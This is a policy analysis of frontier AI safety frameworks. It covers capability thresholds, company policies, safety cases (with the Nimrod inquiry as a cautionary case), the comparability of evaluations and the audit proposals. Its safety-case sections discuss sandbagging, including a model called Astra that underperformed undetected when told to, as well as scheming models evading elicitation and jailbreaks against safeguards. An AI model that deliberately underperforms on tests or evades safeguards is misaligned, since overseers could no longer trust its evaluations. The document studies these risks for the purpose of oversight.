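An ability threshold is easier to test than an added-harm threshold, and it stays the same when outside conditions change. An added-harm threshold is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the same kind of uncertain estimates that made a numerical limit hard to apply.

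With either kind, a baseline that moves forward with each release can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raises the beginner's chance by one percentage point, the tenth adds only one point compared with its predecessor but ten compared with a fixed starting date. OpenAI avoids this problem by fixing its comparison at 2021. Anthropic similarly fixes the baseline for its separate threshold on novel weapons, using a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

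When a model crosses a fixed threshold, the safeguards or release decision that follows can still depend on competitors' models. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reasoning that one more similar model may add little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve a decision that rests heavily on comparisons with competitors.

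### How the commitments have changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy included a strict if-then commitment. It paired levels of ability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI.

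In the October 2024 entry of its public revision log, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses in the first year of its policy. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The policy also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times the resources crossed a threshold. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, and it acknowledged that its methods could not predict one with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

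Before Version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace.

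The change affects some thresholds more than others. For weapons that beginners could make with AI help, Anthropic still promises to maintain the protections it already has. The change is greater for AI that automates AI research. The industry recommendation for that threshold includes protecting a model's weights even from the most capable states, while Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and test its models' alignment, with no guarantee about the resulting level of safety. Anthropic must still delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. In return for this flexibility, the company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

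Other revisions loosened some rules and tightened others. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its new framework allows the release of a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. The old rule was simpler to check, but it would have blocked a dangerous model even if its safeguards were excellent. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels that bring in proportionate measures earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, notes that this version also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

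Automated research also shows that testers cannot always observe abilities in advance. Anthropic's threshold is met if, among other things, the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In February 2026, the company wrote that ruling out the earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November the company determined it had met the threshold, based on future models it expected rather than anything it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof could be too late, but an outsider cannot repeat such a forecast as a laboratory could repeat Astra's attack on a browser.

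### How much the policies commit companies to

METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. Naver had conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, Magic had thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, and Amazon and xAI had both but no conditions for halting development. METR assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite.

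Such a count shows whether an element is present but reveals little about how demanding it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the process. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

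Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, which means other frameworks already contained much of what a typical one lacked. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The graders also found that companies often qualified important actions, including pauses, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

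The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who was also one of the graders. Under that proposal, companies should state the maximum risk they accept as a probability and a severity, so a company that distrusts such estimates loses points. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and that they assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. For a minimum standard, though, written commitments matter a great deal because they are what outsiders can hold a company to.

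### What ability leaves out

Critics object that ability is a poor proxy for risk. A developer could offer the same model to twenty vetted security firms, to the general public through a monitored service, or as a free download of its weights. An ability test would give the same result in all three cases, although the risks are very different. Risk also depends on defenses, since a model that finds flaws in browsers is much less dangerous if browser makers can use it first and users install the fixes quickly. A threshold based on ability alone could restrict a model that only careful people can use, but not a slightly weaker one that anybody can download and modify.

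Defenders of thresholds can reply that a model's capabilities only have to start the process, and the rest of the rule can deal with access and safeguards. Existing frameworks already do some of this. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it significantly changes how people can use a model, for instance by releasing the weights, and it counts restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Astra's release also limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a smaller group.

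This answers the objection for choices the developer controls. Outside defenses are harder to write into a rule, because the developer doesn't control how quickly hospitals update their software or whether a vaccine exists, and both can change after release. A condition that relies on them needs regular review, but review is of little use once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

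Each condition that the reply adds makes the rule more accurate but also shifts the decision from the test to an overall judgment about the remaining risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that it aims to balance safety with innovation. These frameworks use "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize" as pass criteria, and the company that wants to release the model decides whether it has met them.

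Capability thresholds are therefore a good way to decide which models need scrutiny, at least where testers can observe the ability directly. They are much less useful for showing that a model is safe enough. A common minimum standard built on them would have to state how well the safeguards must work and let someone other than the developer check. In Astra's case, that would have meant deciding in advance how many jailbreak attempts all the safeguards together had to withstand, and which results would block the model's release.

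## The case for requiring a written safety argument

A refusal rate of 91.5%, like Astra's, is reassuring only if someone can explain why the other 8.5% of requests won't lead to serious harm. Some researchers would require the developer to write that explanation as a safety case, which reviewers would then try to find flaws in. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry formally introduced it. Industries from car manufacturing to healthcare have since adopted it.

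Supporters doubt that any fixed pass mark could suit systems this new. The CPSC can hold every medicine bottle to the same percentages because bottles are much alike and children's ability to open them doesn't change. A pass mark on an AI benchmark may be useless a year later, once every leading model scores near the maximum. A requirement to argue for safety stays useful longer because the developer has to find evidence that suits its current model.

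Requiring a written safety argument puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about the system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an "affirmative safety" regime, in which developers have to prove safety in advance instead of waiting for others to find failures. Governments would need enough expertise to check the proof.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

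Suppose a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) splits this claim into three: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five, and the company shuts the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends, so the argument also needs a side-claim that there will be no delays. Evidence, such as a successful drill of the shutdown procedure, supports the most detailed claims.

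Other steps replace a claim that nobody can check with a similar, checkable one. A developer can't observe every future attack, but it can test whether its model fails a set of hacking exercises. The side-claim is that the exercises are enough like real attacks for the result to apply to them.

A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the argument. It may contradict a claim, discredit the evidence or show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if executives would ignore the shutdown procedure under commercial pressure, a successful drill is little evidence that the procedure would work in a real emergency. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues use, one unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one.

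### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious cyber harm. They think developers already rely on this argument without spelling it out. In the template's main branch, each claim rests on the next:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
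2. The model would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
3. It cannot raise a technical person with no hacking expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
4. It performs no better than an apprentice on two sets of tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
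5. In an automated test with human oversight, it did not score above the apprentice's level.

The last claim reports a test result, which a second reviewer can check. Using that result to support the first claim is much harder. The result supports the fourth claim only if the testers brought out everything the model could do. For the most demanding cases, the template requires testers to try different prompts, tools and additional training until further effort brings little improvement. They must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

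The fourth claim supports the third only if the tasks predict success in real attacks and the apprentice's score is accurate. The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player searches a target system for hidden text. They are easy to grade, but volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on.

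To infer the second claim from the third, the developer has to consider other attackers, methods and targets. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest routes to harm, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so developers might need government help to find the easiest routes.

A separate branch covers new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. The developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and shut the model down if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. The objection seems right, because monitoring can limit the damage from a new attack but can't show that there won't be one.

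Goemans and colleagues also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Their template uses the word "unacceptable" instead of a number because they think a number would suggest more rigor than current methods can provide.

### When the model has the ability

The argument that a model would not help attackers "even without safeguards" works only while models are weak. It is false for a model like Astra, which built a working attack on a web browser, so no developer could use it for such a model, however good the safeguards are.

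The developer then needs a different argument. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but argues that safeguards prevent its harmful use. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model will behave well even where nothing prevents it from doing harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a control argument for a hypothetical large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, and that it would notice a rising risk and respond before the threshold was crossed. The sketch allows a month for this, a figure the paper calls arbitrary.

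These arguments are harder to make. A model that fails a fair test of ability will probably fail again next week, but people who want to misuse it keep looking for ways around the safeguards, and one of them can publish a method that works for everyone. Astra's refusal rate would be only one of several pieces of evidence in a control argument.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the day could deceive their testers. But when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. A developer can no longer rule this out by saying that models lack the skill, though the result doesn't show that a model would do it unprompted. The ability to underperform undetected weakens safety arguments based on inability as well as those based on trustworthiness, since both rely on how the model behaves in tests.

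### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some side-claims, including the claim that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would not accept that in a regulated safety case. They want regulation to require developers to justify each assumption behind their evaluations to outside experts, and to publish those assumptions unless doing so would help attackers.

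For an existing model, they list three assumptions. The first is complete threat modeling, meaning that evaluators have considered every route to harm that an attacker, or the model itself, could find. The second is that the test tasks are valid proxies for the dangerous ones, meaning that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the test task. If a model could do the dangerous task without the tested skill, failing the test would be little reassurance. The third is adequate elicitation.

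Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts who understand how attackers think, and they can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. Developers are much less likely to be able to justify all three for a model that acts on its own. The model might notice ways to cause harm that no human would, and evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities even though it might be trying to hide them.

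Developers rely on seven further assumptions when they use today's tests to predict whether the next model will be safe to train. One is that warning signs will appear far enough ahead of a dangerous ability for developers to stop in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method can predict whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the ability, or how large it will be.

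They would halt development if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Applied strictly to autonomous systems, this rule would immediately stop much of frontier AI development, since they believe several of the assumptions currently have no good justification. A critic could reply that a requirement no developer can meet is a moratorium, and that its supporters should defend it as one. Someone who rejects the halt can still accept their narrower point that evaluations are worth running when the assumptions are poorly justified, but that developers should not then present the results as proof of safety.

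### How confident anyone can be

Even a well-built argument leaves some doubt, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to measure it. If a claim C is true whenever its parts S₁ to Sₙ and its side-claim W are all true, and these are independent of one another, then the confidence in C is

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and gives a lower bound even if they are related:

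P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))].

They applied both formulas to the seven-day claim, which has seven components: three links between a claim and its evidence, and four side-claims. For illustration, they gave the links probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and allowed for some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of 0.2, while adding up the doubts left a confidence of zero. For an overall confidence of 95%, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. A full safety case is far larger, and with 70 independent components, each would need about 99.93%.

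The formulas also penalize thoroughness. When a developer states an assumption that was previously implicit, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument is now more transparent. The researchers behind Assurance 2.0 accept that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments.

Some of the probabilities require a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. To estimate these, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried the Delphi method with language models in place of the experts. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its probabilities fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

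On 100 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened better than the site's own forecasts did. The panel then judged eight defeaters in the cyber template and gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, which was that a scheming model could get around additional training meant to reveal its abilities. Ten runs gave similar answers, so the method is fairly repeatable, but the panel's fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. The weighting could also favor copies that ignore good counterarguments, since their answers look consistent.

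Many practitioners distrust such numbers no matter who supplies them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigor. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that producing the estimates was useful mainly because it improved the argument and showed which doubts to investigate first.

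Confidence in a claim is also different from the risk that the claim allows. Suppose a safety case argues that the chance of a catastrophic attack is at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the chance would be 1 in 10 a year should the argument be wrong, the overall chance is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006,

or about six times the claimed limit. Most of the danger comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

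High confidence in a claim may also come mostly from prior belief rather than the evidence. If people were 98% sure of a claim before reading the safety case and are 99% sure afterward, the document has added almost nothing to their confidence. Assurance 2.0 compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence, for example with the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C), which is zero when the evidence leaves the probability unchanged.

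### The Nimrod

The people who wrote the safety case for Britain's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, were almost certain before they began that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

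*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 (executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one involving the hot pipe, and hid from its customer how many it had left that way. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk as tolerable.

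Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm this belief. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing the safety case and that very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called military safety cases in general self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be.

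AI developers face the same temptation, usually with more money at stake. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could also become "paper safety", because researchers mostly design them for deployment, after developers have made the main decisions about the model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering choices made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. A clean record is also weaker evidence for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because each new model can do things its predecessors could not.

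### Independent review and contrary evidence

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended making them shorter, involving the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, but the criticisms lasted. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, has a chapter on the Nimrod and the pitfalls of safety cases, and ONR gives its nuclear inspectors a similar appendix.

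Defenders of safety cases for AI would make the search for contrary evidence part of the process. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the developer to a defense lawyer, who may argue one side as strongly as possible because a prosecutor argues the other. The team would first look for reasons its own argument might be wrong, followed by colleagues who had not worked on it and then by outsiders. The researchers cite a missile defense system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe.

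But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, which approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Independence helps little if the reviewer isn't diligent, or if the developer controls what the reviewer sees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers give reviewers the exact model version under review, the known defeaters and remaining doubts, and enough detail to judge whether the tests are valid. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording why the developer dismissed each doubt, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Regulators could also test the reviewers by planting errors, as Murray and colleagues did with their cybersecurity expert.

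AI makes it easier to repeat QinetiQ's mistake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. A company under time pressure can now use AI to draft a coherent case that nobody there understands. The paper proposes that the decision-maker state in writing what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them.

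Reviewers also have to want to find problems. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) warned of the "false comfort" of consensus and praised the awkward person at the back of the room. His warning is useful for anyone who hopes to settle questions of AI safety by agreement.

These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from individual cases. *Safety Cases* still leaves open to what extent, and in what circumstances, safety cases achieve what people need from them.

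### What every developer would still have to meet

Reviewers can judge each safety case on its own and still hold all of them to a common minimum, much as courts judge each case on its own facts but apply the same standard of proof. Regulators could require every developer to argue for the same top claim, with the same level of acceptable risk, and to justify the same list of assumptions. Developers could still choose their own arguments and evidence. A reviewer would need the power to reject the safety case, and approval would lapse when something important changed, such as the tools available to the model or public access to its weights.

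Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety case arguments into rigid rules, because the method's advantage is that it adapts to the system and its setting. But they favor industry standards, like those carmakers follow, for particular hazards. Regulators could therefore set fixed requirements for well-understood hazards and require a safety argument for the others.

UK nuclear regulation combines a safety case for each site with numerical risk boundaries that inspectors use. A safety case can similarly show that an AI developer has met a limit on risk or kept a dangerous ability under control, but it cannot set the limit. There is also no agreed level of confidence that a safety case for frontier AI must provide, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues knew of no standard guidance in 2025 on how to assess that confidence. Without an agreed limit and level of confidence, two competent reviewers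 could agree about every weakness in a safety case and still disagree about whether the model should be released.

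## The case for agreeing first on how systems are tested

Some researchers expect the argument over acceptable risk to last for years, but think people could agree much sooner on how to test a model properly and report the results. People could set pass marks once results from different laboratories were comparable.

The rule for weighing a wrong pass against a wrong failure, p > S / (S + D), shows why it might work to agree on tests first. A hospital that wants to use a model and a bank that fears hackers will disagree about S, the harm from holding back a safe system, and D, the harm from passing a dangerous one. They can still agree on how to estimate p, the probability that the system is dangerous, because a misleading test helps neither of them.

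A common pass mark also works only if results are comparable. Suppose a standard exempts a model from extra safeguards if it solves fewer than 20% of a set of hacking exercises. One laboratory gives the model a single attempt at each exercise. Another gives it ten and counts an exercise as solved if any attempt works. If the model has a 5% chance of success on every attempt, the first laboratory will report about 5% and the second about 40%, because 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40. The model would qualify for the exemption only at the first laboratory, even though both reported their results accurately.

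### How far apart results are now

The number of attempts is only one of many settings that affect a score. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, collected examples of others. In a 2023 study, subtle changes to prompt format changed the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic found that a change as small as an extra space before an answer could move a score by about five points. Today's models may be less sensitive, but even five points could decide a close case.

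*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined whether published test results can be compared, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, the record lacked at least one setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

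Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary abilities, not dangerous ones. Companies may also have private logs of settings that are missing from the public record. The 51.9% comes from the small minority of results that more than one organization reported, which may not be typical. Even so, a regulator who applied a pass mark to this record would often be unable to tell whether two companies' scores differed because of their models or their tests.

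Some differences are due to chance. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

OpenAI assembled 20 recent browser flaws to check Astra's abilities. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a 20-task test has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so scores between 28% and 72% would be unsurprising. With 400 tasks, that range narrows to 45–55%. A pass mark therefore needs a minimum number of tasks as well as a percentage.

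### What researchers already recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, once described the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature. It wrote in its *Issue Brief* that researchers had "little scientific consensus" to draw on when they designed safety evaluations. Since then, many groups have published recommendations, and the difficulty now is that these overlap and use different terms.

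Several of these are reporting standards, which list what an evaluator should disclose. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) covers the chemical and biological evaluations that developers describe in their model reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar record for audits. *PREP-Eval v1.0* adds preregistration, in which evaluators commit to a plan before running the test. This makes it harder to search the results afterward for the analysis most favorable to a model.

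Reuel and colleagues systematically reviewed such proposals to find out what they have in common. They started with 748 sources from two databases, an AI search tool, experts' suggestions and the citations in other papers. After screening, they kept 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and extracted 730 recommendations. Two reviewers independently classified each one by the stage of testing it concerned, what it applied to and what it was meant to achieve. They agreed at least 87% of the time on questions that allowed only one category, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

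The recommendations were mostly about disclosure. Transparency or accountability was a goal of 78% of them, and 44% concerned reporting. Only 6% concerned stress testing, 5% monitoring after release and 2% the technical tools for running a test. Reuel and colleagues infer that the literature treats weak evaluation more as a failure to disclose than as a failure to test well. If that is right, these papers are a better guide to describing a test than to running one on a model that might deliberately underperform.

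How the sources were selected may have affected this picture. All 27 of the experts' suggestions passed the first screening, compared with 42 of the 612 papers from one of the two databases. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts and citations could favor well-known work. They also left out the testing of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) because recommendations for testing them were only beginning to appear.

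Where papers disagreed, the team recorded the conflicting advice without trying to reconcile it. The team then condensed the recommendations into 32 practices for a panel of experts to judge.

| Stage | Number of practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | 12 | Define the ability the test measures and how it relates to real use |
| Preparing to run it | 8 | Check whether the model saw the questions in training or can tell that it is in a test |
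| Running it | 3 | Log the settings actually used and any departure from the plan |
| Maintaining it | 3 | State when evaluators should revise or retire the test |
| Reporting the results | 6 | Explain which interpretations the evidence supports |

### The Evals-Consensus Delphi

Evals-Consensus, a group developing shared guidance for AI evaluation, put 32 practices to 121 participants in four groups. After two rounds, the participants reached consensus on 27 of the practices and on 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced the resulting guidance, which also followed a public consultation. Individuals and organizations around the world signed a statement in support.

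This is the best evidence so far that researchers can agree on measurement while they still disagree about acceptable risk. But the panel agreed on only 67% of the sub-items, compared with 84% of the practices, and the sub-items matter more for a minimum standard because inspectors need details to check. For example, one candidate practice is for evaluators to explain who had a role in the test. Its sub-items range from naming whoever built the test to describing the designers' political or ideological commitments. Someone could easily support the general practice and reject some of these details.

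The participants were also judging good practice. Someone can think every evaluator should publish the code needed to repeat a test and still oppose a rule that blocks a model's release when the code is missing. The guidance recommends these practices, which is a weaker claim than saying a test without them is inadequate.

Evals-Consensus describes agreement as "strong" if support exceeds 70% in two or more of the four groups. An item can meet this threshold even if another group objects. Suppose the groups are the same size, and an item has 75% support in two of them and 10% in the other two. Agreement would count as "strong", although only 42.5% of all participants support the item.

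Requiring a large majority of the whole panel would help, but it would not be enough. Suppose three groups contain 100 of the 121 participants, and 90 of those 100 support an item, while all 21 members of the fourth group oppose it. Overall support is still 74%, but if the fourth group were the frontier developers, their sustained opposition would rule out consensus as standards bodies define it.

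Other Delphi studies used different thresholds for agreement. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a study on how to report research about publications, required 80% agreement and noted that 75% is common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required, for some questions, at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it.

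There is a reasonable case for using the two-group rule to choose recommendations, since it prevents any one interest from vetoing a practice that others find useful. But a common floor also binds people who object to it, so anyone proposing one should report the lowest level of support in any group and the reasons for it. The practices labeled "strong consensus" are good candidates for a floor, but the label doesn't show that every important group accepts them.

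### What the government institutes agreed

Governments have been working on the same problem through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus in February 2026.

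UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out fairly general areas of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, check the quality of the results, and try to make sure the results hold outside the test. They should decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use, and adjust the test accordingly. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, let others repeat it, and give the main findings in language policymakers can follow. Tests should also take different languages and cultures into account, since safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

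Ten governments could agree on all of this partly because it is hard to object to. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement from the U.S. standards agency NIST, still described the consensus as preliminary.

The five questions the network left open are closer to what a minimum standard would need. One was whether an evaluation should include a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without one, a regulator has no reason to set the pass mark at 20% rather than 60%. The other four were what to test first when resources are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of just the model inside it.

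In July 2026 the network completed its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that NIST had released for public comment. In an automated evaluation, software, often itself a language model, grades the answers. The network uses three design principles from the NIST draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost.

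For comparing results, the network distinguishes between scoring a model's answers and getting the model to produce them. Evaluators should always score answers using the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. Identical prompts show how different models respond to the same conditions, but a prompt that suits one model may fail to bring out what another can do. An evaluator looking for a model's upper limit may have to change the prompts repeatedly, and should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

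This distinction matters a great deal for dangerous abilities, because people usually need to know the upper limit of what a model can do. Requiring every company to use identical prompts would make the tests look uniform but underestimate some models. Companies would instead have to make a comparable effort, which is harder to specify. To prevent a developer from getting a low score by giving up early, a standard could require a minimum number of expert hours and attempts. It could also adopt the stopping rule in the cyber safety case template, under which testers continue until further effort brings little improvement.

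The network also warns that automated testing may favor abilities that are easy to score over the ones that matter, since software can grade a multiple-choice answer more easily than a plan for an attack. Evaluators should check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample. They should also check whether the model saw the questions in training and whether the leading models all score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

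The guidance covers only existing, automated evaluations, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and models' behavioral tendencies, as well as studies of how much a model helps people complete a task. It would therefore not cover most of the evidence behind Astra's release, including the jailbreak tests and the expert-led attacks on a browser. The network refers evaluators to other work on several of these topics and plans to address agents next.

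The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator can use it to establish that a model scored 30%, but not to decide whether 30% is too high. This exclusion was probably sensible for a first document that ten governments had to agree on, but it means that their most detailed agreement on testing has no pass criterion.

Members have since written separately about some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a paper in which France's institute advises evaluators to start with the decision that a test will inform and ask which results would change it. On the Canadian government page *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, while withholding sensitive material such as biological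 test questions or details of successful jailbreaks. The page lists making results comparable as one purpose of common disclosure principles.

Withholding the questions is prudent, since publishing them could help attackers and let future models learn the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating some of the most important tests. This problem is especially acute in biology. A working group on biological evaluations, whose plans NTI (2026) published in August, made comparability the first of its four lines of work. The group plans to use only lawfully public information and avoid operational detail.

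### Audits and what they can check

Someone with confidential access could check the tests that the public cannot repeat. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors do this for the leading developers. The auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have access to non-public material such as model internals, training processes, internal records and interviews with staff.

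The proposal covers the whole company because a model can cause harm without ever going on sale, for example if someone steals it or if it misbehaves while the company's own engineers use it. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

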